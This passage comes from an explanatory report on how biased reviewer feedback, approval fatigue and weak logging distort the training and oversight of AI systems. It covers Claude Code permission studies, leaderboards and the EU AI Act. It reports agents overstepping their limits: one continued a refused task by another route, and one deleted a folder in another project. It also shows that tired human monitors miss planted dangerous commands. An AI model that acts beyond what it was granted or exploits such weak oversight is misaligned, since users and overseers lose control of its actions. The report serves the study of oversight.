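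They motivate the work with a deployed system whose ratings suggested 34% quality when the "recovered true quality" was 83%. Their source is Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, a defensive publication, which inventors release to stop others from patenting an idea. Its abstract contains neither figure, and Morandi is an author of both documents. Without an account of how anyone checked the 83%, the 49-point gap is an unconfirmed claim and a poor guide to how large the bias is elsewhere.

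A company can measure the bias more directly by having people rate a random sample of conversations, including those that users didn't rate. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest comparing their estimate with such a sample. This is much cheaper than releasing rejected refunds, because users have already seen the answers and the method requires only the raters' time. Like any second review, though, it yields judgements rather than outcomes.

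### Training only on confirmed successes

Developers commonly improve a deployed model by fine-tuning it on the interactions that went well and discarding the rest. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, measures what is lost by discarding them. A small language model reads a customer's message to a bank and chooses which of ten things the customer wants. The log records only whether the choice was right, not which option was correct. Yuan simulated these outcomes from a labelled dataset.

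The alternative method trains on failures as well. It minimises

(r − p)²

where p is the probability the model gives to the option it chose, and r is 1 if that option was right and 0 if it was wrong. A success pushes p up and a failure pushes it down. The table shows the results after 5,000 logged messages. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Training data | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
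|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 85.1% | 6.3 |
| Successes only | 90.5% | 7.8 |
| Successes and failures | 93.1% | 2.5 |
| The right answer for every message | 94.6% | 2.2 |

Training on successes alone made the model more accurate but more overconfident. If a company had let the model act alone whenever its confidence exceeded 95%, the model trained only on successes would have acted on about 2,820 of the 3,080 test messages and been wrong on about 164. The model that also learned from failures would have acted on about 2,290 and been wrong on about 32.

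The successes are mostly cases that the model could already handle, so they provide little information about its weaknesses. Leaving out the failures does more harm when the starting model is often wrong. On an emotion-recognition task, training on successes alone raised accuracy from 54.0% to 61.5%, while training on both successes and failures raised it to 82.7%.

These comparisons rest on a single training run of the success-only method. Part of the advantage on the banking task comes from the task's design. One of the ten options was "other", which was never correct, and 27% of the failures came from choosing it. A model whose training includes failures can easily learn to avoid that option. With 500 logged messages, the two methods were about equally accurate.

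The failures in Yuan's data are outcomes, whereas a reviewer's rejection is a judgement that may be wrong. When Yuan reversed 30% of the recorded outcomes at random, training on both kinds of outcome still lowered accuracy by only 4.1 points if it stopped early. Training to the end lowered accuracy to 73.4%, below that of the starting model. Reviewers' mistakes aren't random, and errors concentrated on one kind of output would probably do more damage, as the systematic errors in Monedo's rejection labels appear to have done.

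The log was also unusually informative because the model chose options at random, with 90% of the weight following its own probabilities and 10% spread evenly over all options. As a result, 58% of the failures involved an option other than the model's top choice, and a model that always took its top choice would not have produced those failures. Every option had a known, nonzero probability of being chosen (its propensity), but weighting by propensity did not make the method that used failures more accurate.

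### Training away from rejected outputs

Training a language model on the rejection of a reply lowers the probability of that reply and of similar ones. If the rejection was a mistake, later versions produce fewer replies of that kind for anyone to approve. Unlike a film that a recommender stops showing, which remains in the catalogue, a kind of reply exists only as something the model might produce.

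Wang and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which developers train a model to maximise its reward, often minus a penalty for moving away from its starting version. With the standard penalty, of strength β, the optimal model multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a reward model wrongly scores one kind of reply lower than all the others by d, the odds of that kind of reply are multiplied by e^(−d/β).

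Suppose a good kind of reply makes up 20% of the replies people see, and the mistake equals 2β. One round of training reduces the share to 3.3%. If the developers then start each further round from the latest model and keep the same reward model, the share falls to 0.46% and then to 0.06%. Keeping the penalty tied to the original model would hold the share at 3.3%, because the mistake would count only once.

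Leaving rejections out of the training data doesn't prevent this, because a model's probabilities add up to 1, so raising those of accepted outputs lowers the rest. For example, a model might write half of its replies in each of two equally good styles, and reviewers might accept 90% of one and 60% of the other. If each new model exactly reproduces the mix of accepted outputs from the last, the less popular style falls to 40% of the output after one round and 1.7% after ten. If a fifth of the training data in every round consists of unfiltered outputs from the first model, the less popular style levels off at about 24%. Real updates are probably much smaller than these, but they can be frequent. According to daily.dev, Cursor releases a new version of Composer every five hours.

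The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a trained model may produce responses unlike those its reward model was trained on. The reward model must then extrapolate, and as with reviewers' decisions, people are more likely to discover a score that is too high than one that is too low. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes preference data as noisy and adaptively collected, and Nie and colleagues found that averages tend to be too low in that setting.

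Collecting new feedback in every round corrects part of this bias. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), the model generates responses meant to get positive feedback and then receives new feedback on them. Over several rounds it learns which of these responses fail to get positive feedback, but it gets no feedback on kinds of responses it no longer writes.

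Exploration is also harder for language models than in Yuan's task, where random choices among ten options will eventually include each one. A random string of words is almost never a useful reply, so developers would need to know that a kind of reply was missing and generate it deliberately, for example with a saved earlier version of the model.

### Editing an agent's standing instructions

People also shape an AI agent's behaviour by editing the instructions it reads at the start of every session. Programmers often keep these in a file called AGENTS.md, with rules such as "run the tests after every edit". *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (Liu, Yang and Zhao, 2026) models a curator who reads session logs and decides which instructions to add or remove. Removing a rule resembles a permanent rejection, because later logs don't show what effect the rule would have had.

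The logs show how often the agent follows a rule in the file and how often following it does visible harm, but they don't show how much the rule helps unless someone measures the results. For a rule that isn't in the file, the only evidence is an occasional failure that a reviewer traces to its absence. The probability of this happening in a session is δp, where p is the probability that the rule is relevant and δ is the probability that the reviewer then notices it is missing. That probability doesn't measure how much the rule would help.

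Liu and colleagues prove that a policy of deleting the rules an agent ignores most can't take value into account, because its logs would look the same whether a rule was useful or harmful. Suppose the agent runs the tests only 40% of the times it should, saving ten minutes each time, and adds a changelog line 95% of the times it should, saving half a minute each time. The testing rule saves an average of four minutes per relevant case and the changelog rule about 30 seconds, but the policy deletes the testing rule. In the model, the chance of deleting the better rule in such a case approaches 100% as evidence accumulates.

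Keeping every rule doesn't solve the problem either. Each rule takes space and computation in every session, and under the model's assumptions, adding rules never makes the agent follow the others more reliably. If the agent can follow only a limited number of rules on average, the size of the best file is limited, however many candidate rules there are. In experiments with two language models, the best size stayed about the same as the number of candidates grew from 200 to 3,200.

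Liu and colleagues also ask how many sightings should justify adding a rule. Waiting for more sightings avoids useless rules but delays useful ones. The researchers give conditions under which the best threshold is two sightings within a set window. In an illustrative case, each of 20 useless candidate rules has a 0.1% chance per session of looking necessary, and adding one causes a loss of 10 units. A useful rule has a 5% chance per session of being sighted, and each session of delay in adding it causes a loss of one unit. Over 500 sessions, with a window of 100, the expected loss is about 99 units if the curator adds a rule after one sighting, 48 after two and 61 after three.

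The paper's learning algorithm makes up for the missing evidence by experimenting. It loads the candidate rules in small batches, records whether the agent follows them and what it gains, and keeps the best set. A limit on how many edits a reviewer can approve slows this process. Liu and colleagues report that without any measurement of gains, every policy has some case in which its total loss grows in proportion to the number of sessions.

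### Ranking models from uneven votes

Public leaderboards rank language models by showing users two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. Platforms often choose the pairs adaptively, for example by comparing the current leaders more frequently, but votes are still scarce. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that in October 2026 the top model on one mathematics leaderboard could plausibly have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

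Such rankings usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a score β and predicts that model j beats model k with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(βⱼ − βₖ)))

Real preferences don't fit this formula perfectly, because a model may be better at poetry and worse at code. The fitted scores are a compromise between pairs of models, and pairs that the platform shows more often have more influence. Even with the same users and unlimited votes, two platforms could publish different rankings because they chose pairs differently.

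PP-Rank, a method from Sargent and colleagues, applies IPS to the votes, using the probability that the platform would show each pair. It also uses a language model as a judge to predict votes on prompts that no person has rated. Suppose the judge predicts that model A beats model B on 60% of all prompts, but on the prompts with human votes, A's weighted win rate is 8 percentage points lower than the judge predicted. If the judge's predictions get full weight, the method subtracts those 8 points and estimates 52%. This is the same correction as in the doubly robust estimator. The method gives the judge less weight when its predictions are poor.

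Sargent and colleagues tested PP-Rank on real prompts and answers from ten models, but simulated the 10,000 votes with a reward model. The platform compared a random pair 10% of the time and otherwise compared two of the five leading models. The researchers calculated 90% confidence intervals for the difference between every two models' scores. For the worst-covered pair, the interval contained the true difference in only 40% of trials with unweighted votes and 88% with weighted votes. PP-Rank also reached 88%, and its squared error was 36% lower than that of weighted votes alone. The figure was 0% for a standard method that combined votes with the judge but ignored the adaptive choice of pairs.

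Adaptive sampling still has benefits when the analysis accounts for it. With random pairs, the platform identified the best model with confidence in 38% of trials. This rose to 52% when the platform concentrated on models that might be the best, and to 74% when it also used PP-Rank.

However, the platform can't stop showing a pair entirely. Sargent and colleagues prove that if a pair's chance of being shown shrinks to zero and people's votes are partly unpredictable, the error of any well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can't shrink at the usual rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of votes. With a good judge, the platform needs less random sampling. In a separate simulation with four models at different prices, PP-Rank reduced the cost of evaluation by 53% with a perfect judge, 14% with a mediocre one and 0.2% with a useless one, at about the same precision.

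## How people use approve and reject controls

The log entry is the same whether a reviewer reads a request for a minute or clicks through it in half a second. If reviewers mostly click through, the judgements in a training set contain little information, whatever happens to the outcomes. Some of the evidence comes from people supervising AI agents, so it applies directly to AI oversight.

### Prompts, plans and one planted command

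Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. They rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

A yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only when both answers are equally likely. At an approval rate of 97% the maximum is 0.19 bits, and at 61% it is 0.96 bits, about five times as much.

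A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were fine, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. Plans also give users more to judge than single commands do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial products show a single line of raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

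To measure attention, Anthropic used a permission prompt with a known right answer. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

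The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Each saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. The study also didn't measure how often testers refused harmless commands.

Anthropic published these figures to argue for its own automated reviewer, auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, auto mode missed 17%, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic concedes in that article that people who check every action carefully may be worse off if they switch. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The test excluded any action that an employee wrongly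 approved and nobody noticed, so its labels are selective too.

People can do much better in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and 5.9% of the required actions. They had few prompts to answer, plain-language descriptions to read and no other work to do. Overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, also differs from a destructive command.

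### Fatigue as label noise

The table shows how much a click should change the odds that an action is bad. Anthropic's study has no figure for harmless commands, so the table uses real users' 3% rejection rate instead.

| Reviewers | Bad actions rejected | Acceptable actions rejected | Odds after approval | Odds after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 17% | 3% (assumed) | × 0.86 | × 5.7 |
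| Anthropic's testers, after 50 prompts | 5% | 3% (assumed) | × 0.98 | × 1.7 |
| Yan's participants | 59.6% | 5.9% | × 0.43 | × 10 |

After 50 prompts, an approval is almost no evidence that a command is safe.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous and that reviewers reject 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the testers' average. They approve 86 dangerous commands and reject 14, along with 297 harmless ones, so fewer than one rejection in 20 is of a dangerous command. A model that follows the majority label would learn to allow every dangerous command. Fatigue therefore mostly produces wrong approvals, which can later be corrected based on their outcomes.

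Fatigue makes mistaken approvals more common for some actions than others. If an agent tends to delete temporary files at the end of long tasks, tired reviewers will see most of those requests and approve some they should reject, so deletion will look safer in the data than it is. An engineer can check for this only if the log records when each prompt appeared.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default. These are self-reports, so the true shares may be higher. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

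Rejections are also ambiguous because "deny" can mean "don't run this command" or "don't try to do this at all", and a single button records both as the same label. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued the task another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was respecting the refusals. Two-thirds of respondents were also less willing to approve requests that didn't fit the task, so a rejected command may have been harmless but irrelevant.

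### Standing approval

A standing approval, such as a click on "don't ask again", is the opposite of a permanent rejection. It lets later actions of that kind go ahead without anyone judging them, though their outcomes may still be visible.

Suppose the shop's reviewer tells the agent to stop asking about refunds under $200. The warehouse still tests the returned headphones, and every such claim now has a propensity of 1. The outcomes therefore come from an unfiltered sample, like Monedo's unscored loans. The shop pays for this information by refunding some unjustified claims. Other actions may do harm that nobody notices, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong service.

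Standing approvals are common. Anthropic reports these figures for Claude Code, the first two as of June 2026:

- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
- 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers equivalent in practice.
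- 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission prompts.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts stop. The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers and found 291 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In one session, an agent that had been working in one project's folder deleted a folder in another project. A standing approval for a whole tool flagged none of these actions, because it doesn't check what the tool is acting on. The researchers' own system, which limits each approval to a type of location, data and effect, flagged 278. This comparison favours their system, because their framework also defined which actions went beyond authorisation.

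People seem more cautious when they set rules in advance. One group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for only 10. But they approved 67% of the overreach the software then asked them about, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, because Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later and they saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about. Still, the gap suggests that the same click can mean different things under different interfaces, so pooling logs from several interface versions is risky.

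A developer who records automatic actions as "approved" turns one click into many labels. If 400 commands run after a single "don't ask again", the data show 401 approvals but contain only one human judgement. The remaining judgements also become less representative, because they come only from people who left the prompts on. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Human judgements from these sessions will therefore come mostly from cases the automated reviewer flagged as suspicious.

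Outcomes can't fully replace the missing judgements, partly because people hear about some outcomes more than others. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. Measuring risk from that count would require knowing how much work ran with and without approval prompts.

### When people decline to label

A developer who needs more judgements can use active learning, in which a model selects the unlabelled cases whose labels would improve it the most. Standard methods depend on people labelling whatever the model selects, but a doctor may refuse to order a biopsy, and an insurance investigator may decline to open a case.

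Gao, Yin and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *SEL-BALD*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, study what happens when people can decline. The standard method ranks each case x by I(x), the information its label is expected to provide. If e(x) is the probability that a person will agree to label the case, the expected information is

e(x) × I(x)

A case worth 0.6 units with a 2% chance of getting a label has an expected value of 0.012. A less informative case worth 0.2 units with a 50% chance has an expected value of 0.1, so the developer should ask about that one first.

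The developer has to learn e(x) from earlier refusals. The improved method adds a second term for how much a request would reveal about people's willingness to label, and uses optimistic estimates where this is uncertain. In a simulation, looking at a case used 1 unit of a 450-unit budget, and labelling it used 5 more. The simulated people refused every case in one region of the data.

| How the model selected cases | Budget spent on looking | Accuracy |
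|---|---|---|
| Most informative | 95% | 0.55 |
| At random | 91% | 0.78 |
| Weighted by estimated chance of a label | 39% | 0.76 |
| Weighted, with exploration of what people will label | 53% | 0.99 |

The standard method kept selecting cases that people wouldn't label, so it took about 430 looks to get four or five labels. Weighting cases by the estimated chance that people would label them produced the most labels, but many came from the wrong places because the early estimates were poor.

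The 0.99 accuracy applies only to the kinds of case that people sometimes label. Gao and colleagues excluded the others from the test because a model can perform arbitrarily badly on them. Their method avoids sending reviewers requests they will refuse, but it provides no information about cases that everyone refuses to label. If reviewers can skip requests to look again at rejected proposals, the data will still contain no second review of the proposals they always skip.

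### Disagreement between moderators

Even attentive reviewers disagree. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two audits of large Reddit forums in which moderators re-examined old comments. Two moderators in the same audit disagreed on 13% of comments in one forum and 23% in the other (the paper's introduction gives the lower figure as 16%). The disagreement rates between the audit decisions and the original ones were 26% and 28%.

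These disagreement rates give a rough estimate of label noise. If every case has a right answer and each moderator independently gets it wrong with probability r, two moderators disagree with probability 2r(1 − r). Disagreement of 13% to 23% then implies that each moderator is wrong 7% to 13% of the time. The true error rate is higher if moderators tend to make the same mistakes, because they agree when they are both wrong.

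Moderators rarely find out when they disagree, because usually only one person decides each case. The Venire system selects cases for a panel to review. It uses a language model trained on past decisions to predict how each moderator would rule. If the first moderator's decision differs from the predicted majority, Venire gives the case high priority for a second vote, and a third vote breaks any tie.

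Koshy and colleagues simulated sending only some cases to panels, using comments that several people had already rated. On 107,620 comments rated for toxicity, sending just over 30% of cases to panels made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. For 1,000 cases, that means about 300 second votes instead of 1,000, plus tie-breaks. In a more realistic test, 34 crowdworkers applied one forum's rule against rudeness, and the model had only 3,280 training labels. Getting close to the same result then required panels on about 60% of cases.

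Selecting the cases most likely to split the moderators worked less well. It uncovered more disagreements than random selection but didn't make decisions more consistent, because an extra vote on an evenly split case is about as likely to be in the minority as in the majority.

"Consistent" means that the decision matches the majority of raters, so panels recover the team's usual judgement rather than the outcome. The model can also influence that judgement. When six moderators tried Venire, four used its predictions as a "gut check" and declined to start a panel when the prediction matched their own view. If the model has learned the team's mistakes, this habit would keep those mistakes from being reviewed. By analogy, a company could use Venire's method to choose which rejected AI outputs get a second review, but it should also select some at random.

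### Whether undo changes decisions

Letting reviewers undo rejections might make them more accurate, or it might make them careless. A direct test would vary whether reviewers of AI output can undo a rejection and measure how their decisions change, but no published experiment appears to have done this.

The closest evidence comes from visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in luggage, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in one artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. The same effect may partly explain why testers approved a single dangerous command among dozens of routine ones.

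Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 people to look for tools among other objects in images. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When only 2% of images contained a tool, people without the key missed 31% of the tools and people with it missed 10%. Before corrections, people with the key had missed 27%, about the same as those without it, so the option to undo hadn't made their first answers noticeably more careless. In many of the misses, people had seen the tool but pressed the wrong key out of habit.

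Reviewers can't undo a mistake they don't notice. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that later studies found only a marginal benefit from undo when the search was difficult. Fleck and Mitroff's participants also made almost no false alarms, the equivalent of wrong rejections, so the experiment is evidence about undoing wrong approvals. A reviewer can undo the approval of an AI agent's action only if there is a short delay before the action or its effects are reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies 536 software tools by whether their effects can be undone, but it doesn't study reviewers' behaviour.

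General research on decisions suggests that being able to undo a decision may have drawbacks. A 2016 review, *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility*, found that people are less satisfied with reversible decisions and regret them more. In experiments reported in *Keeping one's options open*, decisions that people could still change stayed on their minds and reduced their working memory. A reviewer with hundreds of reversible rejections might tire sooner, though these studies didn't involve review queues.

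The missing experiment would randomly assign reviewers to permanent or reversible rejection and give both groups the same items with known right answers. It would count wrong rejections both before and after reversals, because the option to undo could lead reviewers to make more wrong rejections at first but leave fewer in the end. To detect a rise in initial wrong rejections from 10% to 12% of good items, the experiment would need about 3,800 decisions on good items in each group, at a 5% significance level and 80% power. It would need more if each reviewer made many of the decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be alike.

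## What an oversight interface should record

Most corrections for wrong rejections need facts that a company can't reconstruct later. A shop can reread a refund claim it has kept, but it can't find out afterwards how likely the claim was to reach a reviewer or how long the reviewer looked at it. The oversight interface, the software in which reviewers see and decide on proposals, has to record these facts at the time.

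| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The full proposal and its context, including rejected proposals | Second review, and scoring by later models |
| Every candidate the system generated but didn't show | Estimates for a different ranking or filter |
| Why the item reached review, and with what probability | Estimates for all proposals, not just reviewed ones |
| The reviewer, and the rule that assigned the item | Comparisons between strict and lenient reviewers |
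| Versions of the model, guidelines and interface | Separating changes in the agent from changes in the review |
| What the reviewer saw, in what order and for how long | Finding clicks without reading, and information the log omits |
| The judgement, its reason and the reviewer's confidence | Training labels, and probabilities for missing outcomes |
| The action taken, and the chance of release | Reweighting by propensity |
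| The later outcome, or "unknown" | Checking judgements against results |

An oversight interface should record the candidates that reviewers never see. An agent might consider a full refund, a partial refund and a replacement, but show only the option with the highest score. If the reviewer rejects that option and the log leaves out the other two, a developer can't tell whether the agent had considered a better one. Automatic filters can leave a similar gap. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends a filter that removes policy violations before reviewers see them. Unless the software logs what the filter removes, no one can see or undo those rejections later.

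Seeing a system's proposal first can influence a reviewer's judgement. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) suggests asking reviewers for their own decision before showing them the system's, if there is time. It cites an audit which found that police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. A log of final decisions can't show how often police agreed with the system and how often they just deferred to it, but recording their initial judgements would help to separate the two.

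The paper also describes software that inserts fictional threats into baggage X-rays to keep screeners alert. A company that plants test items like these has to mark them in the log, or they will end up in the training data as real cases.

### Four refund claims

In this example, a shop sends a reviewer every refund proposal over $100 and a random 5% of the smaller ones. The shop pays a random 10% of the claims that reviewers reject as unjustified. The software stores the full proposals and the options that were not shown separately, under the claim number.

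| Claim | Why reviewed (chance) | Reviewer | Agent / guidelines | What the reviewer opened | Judgement | Chance of release | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Headphones, $180 | Over $100 (1) | R14, random | 3.2 / 7 | Message, photo; 41 seconds | Approve, sure | 1 | Paid | Justified |
| 2. Coat, $140 | Over $100 (1) | R22, random | 3.2 / 7 | Message; 6 seconds | Reject as unjustified, unsure | 0.1 | Held | Unknown |
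| 3. Kettle, $35 | Random check (0.05) | R14, random | 3.2 / 8 | Message, order history; 33 seconds | Reject as unjustified, unsure | 0.1 | Held, sent to R31 for second review | Unknown |
| 4. Lamp, $120 | Over $100 (1) | R22, random | 3.2 / 8 | Message, photo; 19 seconds | Reject as unjustified, sure | 0.1 | Paid after random draw | Justified |

Only claim 4 reveals a wrong rejection. When R31 decides on the kettle, the software should add a new entry and keep R14's rejection, so the shop can compare the two decisions.

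The chances at successive stages multiply, so if the lottery had released the kettle claim, its outcome would have had a weight of 1/(0.05 × 0.1) = 200 in an estimate of how many small claims reviewers would wrongly reject.

A hypothetical month of such data shows how much the conclusions depend on individual columns. The agent makes 10,000 proposals, 1,000 of them over $100. Reviewers reject 200 of these large claims, 140 as unjustified and 60 for other reasons. They also reject 18 of the 450 small claims they check. Of the 140 claims rejected as unjustified, the lottery selects 14 for payment, and 6 of those prove justified. Second reviewers approve another 30 of the 140, and 27 of those prove justified. Halfway through the month, new guidelines raise the rejection rate for large claims from 12% to 28%.

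| Missing information | Question | Answer with it | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching review | What share of all proposals would reviewers reject? | 5.6% | 15.0% |
| Reason for rejection | How many large claims did reviewers consider unjustified? | 140 | 200 |
| Whether the lottery or a second reviewer released a claim | How many of those 140 rejections were wrong? | About 60 | About 105 |
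| "Unknown" as a possible outcome | How many of those 140 rejections were wrong? | About 60 | 33 |
| Version of the guidelines | How often do reviewers now reject large claims? | 28% | 20% |

Each small claim in the random check stands for 20, so reviewers would reject 200 + 18 × 20 = 560 of the 10,000 proposals, or 5.6%. Without the selection chances, an analyst would divide 218 rejections by 1,450 reviews and get 15%. In the third row, the figure calculated without the chances is too high because second reviewers pick out the claims that look best. Combining their 30 claims with the lottery's 14 gives 33 justified claims out of 44, which implies 105 out of 140. The lottery claims alone give a better estimate of 60, but it is still rough, with a standard error of about 18, because it comes from only 14 releases.

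Other gaps in the records make some calculations impossible. If the shop had deleted the rejected claims, second reviewers couldn't have found the 27 justified claims among them. If it hadn't recorded who reviewed each claim, it couldn't have compared strict and lenient reviewers.

### Separate values for separate facts

"Rejected" is the reviewer's judgement, while "confirmed bad" and "unknown" describe the outcome. If the software stores both in one status column, each update overwrites the previous value. Claim 4 would change from "rejected" to "paid" to "justified", and the evidence of the reviewer's mistake would be lost.

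"Unknown" also covers both the pending outcome of a refund the shop paid yesterday and the outcome of a held refund, which will never arrive unless someone releases the money. A developer who counts pending cases as good will overrate the newest proposals, because complaints take time to arrive. Logging the date by which each outcome should be known can prevent this.

The log should distinguish actions a reviewer rejected from actions blocked because no one responded in time. AWS advises that when a request times out, the software should escalate it or fall back to a safe default, typically blocking the action. If the log has no value such as "timed out" for these cases, the agent will seem to make more bad proposals when reviewers are busy. The opposite error is possible in LangChain, which has a "respond" option for answering an agent's question. Its documentation warns against using this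 option to deny an action, because the software treats the reply as a successful result.

Reviewers also reject proposals for reasons that have nothing to do with quality:

| Reason | What the developer learns | What the shop does next |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | The reviewer thinks the refund is unjustified | Holds it for possible second review or random release |
| Not now | The refund may be right later, for example once the parcel arrives | Brings it back on a set date |
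| Duplicate | The same claim is already in the log | Links it to the original and uses that outcome |
| Out of scope | The agent shouldn't handle this type of claim | Passes it to the right team |

With a single reject button, all of these become negative examples. In the month above, the 60 rejections for other reasons would make up 30% of the negative labels for large claims. Rejecting a duplicate of a justified refund would train the model to treat the same claim as both good and bad. The lottery would also pay some customers twice. Giving each reason its own button avoids an extra click, but a long list would slow reviewers down, and those in a hurry would probably choose whatever was closest.

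### What guidance and agent platforms ask for

AWS comes closest to recommending the full list. It asks companies to log the operation under review, the reviewer's identity, decision and rationale, any escalation, and the times of notification and response. It also tells them to save the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the potential consequences before notifying the reviewer, so the context of rejected actions should be preserved. It doesn't mention the chance that an action reaches review, the candidates the reviewer wasn't shown or the later outcome. The two timestamps are also a poor measure of the reviewer's attention. A reviewer who gets a notification at 9:00, opens it at 9:55 and clicks four seconds later will appear to have taken 55 minutes.

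Claude Code can export its activity to a company's own monitoring system. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, the software creates a result entry when an action finishes, but not when someone rejects the action. Even for accepted actions, "success" records whether the tool worked, not whether using it was a good idea, so a command that deletes the wrong folder can be recorded as a success.

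The documentation distinguishes six sources for a decision, including configuration settings, "user_permanent" and "user_temporary". An analyst can use these to avoid counting an automatic approval as a fresh human judgement. However, the fields Anthropic lists for a permission decision don't include a reason. The export also hides the text of prompts and responses by default, which protects privacy but removes context. An identifier links each decision to the session transcript, but Anthropic warns that the transcript's format changes between versions, which can break such links.

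The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests having reviewers explain rejections and recommends checking a larger share of decisions when the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also recommends openness about sampling methods, but it doesn't ask for each item's sampling rate, which an analyst needs to combine the results.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes logging and oversight duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including many used for recruitment and credit scoring. The shop's refund agent probably isn't one. The duties don't apply yet, because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI of July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Types of system already on the market by then are generally exempt until their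 design changes significantly.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work in use. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a police list. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, an online copy of the provision, lists the minimum contents of these logs: the times of each use, the reference database, the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An investigator couldn't use this minimum to find people the software missed, because it leaves out inputs without a match. But storing the faces of everyone who didn't match would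 be a serious intrusion on privacy.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and to stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much. The article does not require anyone to check whether their overrides were right. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. One person's doubt is enough to block action, so this rule guards against wrong approvals but not wrong rejections.

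The European Commission's *Article 15* deals with feedback loops most directly. It requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, applies this to a recruitment tool that receives outcome data only for the candidates it advanced. It is less clear whether the rule covers a company that occasionally retrains its model on reviewers' rejections, because the bias then comes from people's decisions as well as the system's outputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article more generally.

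Technical standards may eventually supply the details. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, has appeared, and that the rest are still in development.

### How long to keep rejected items

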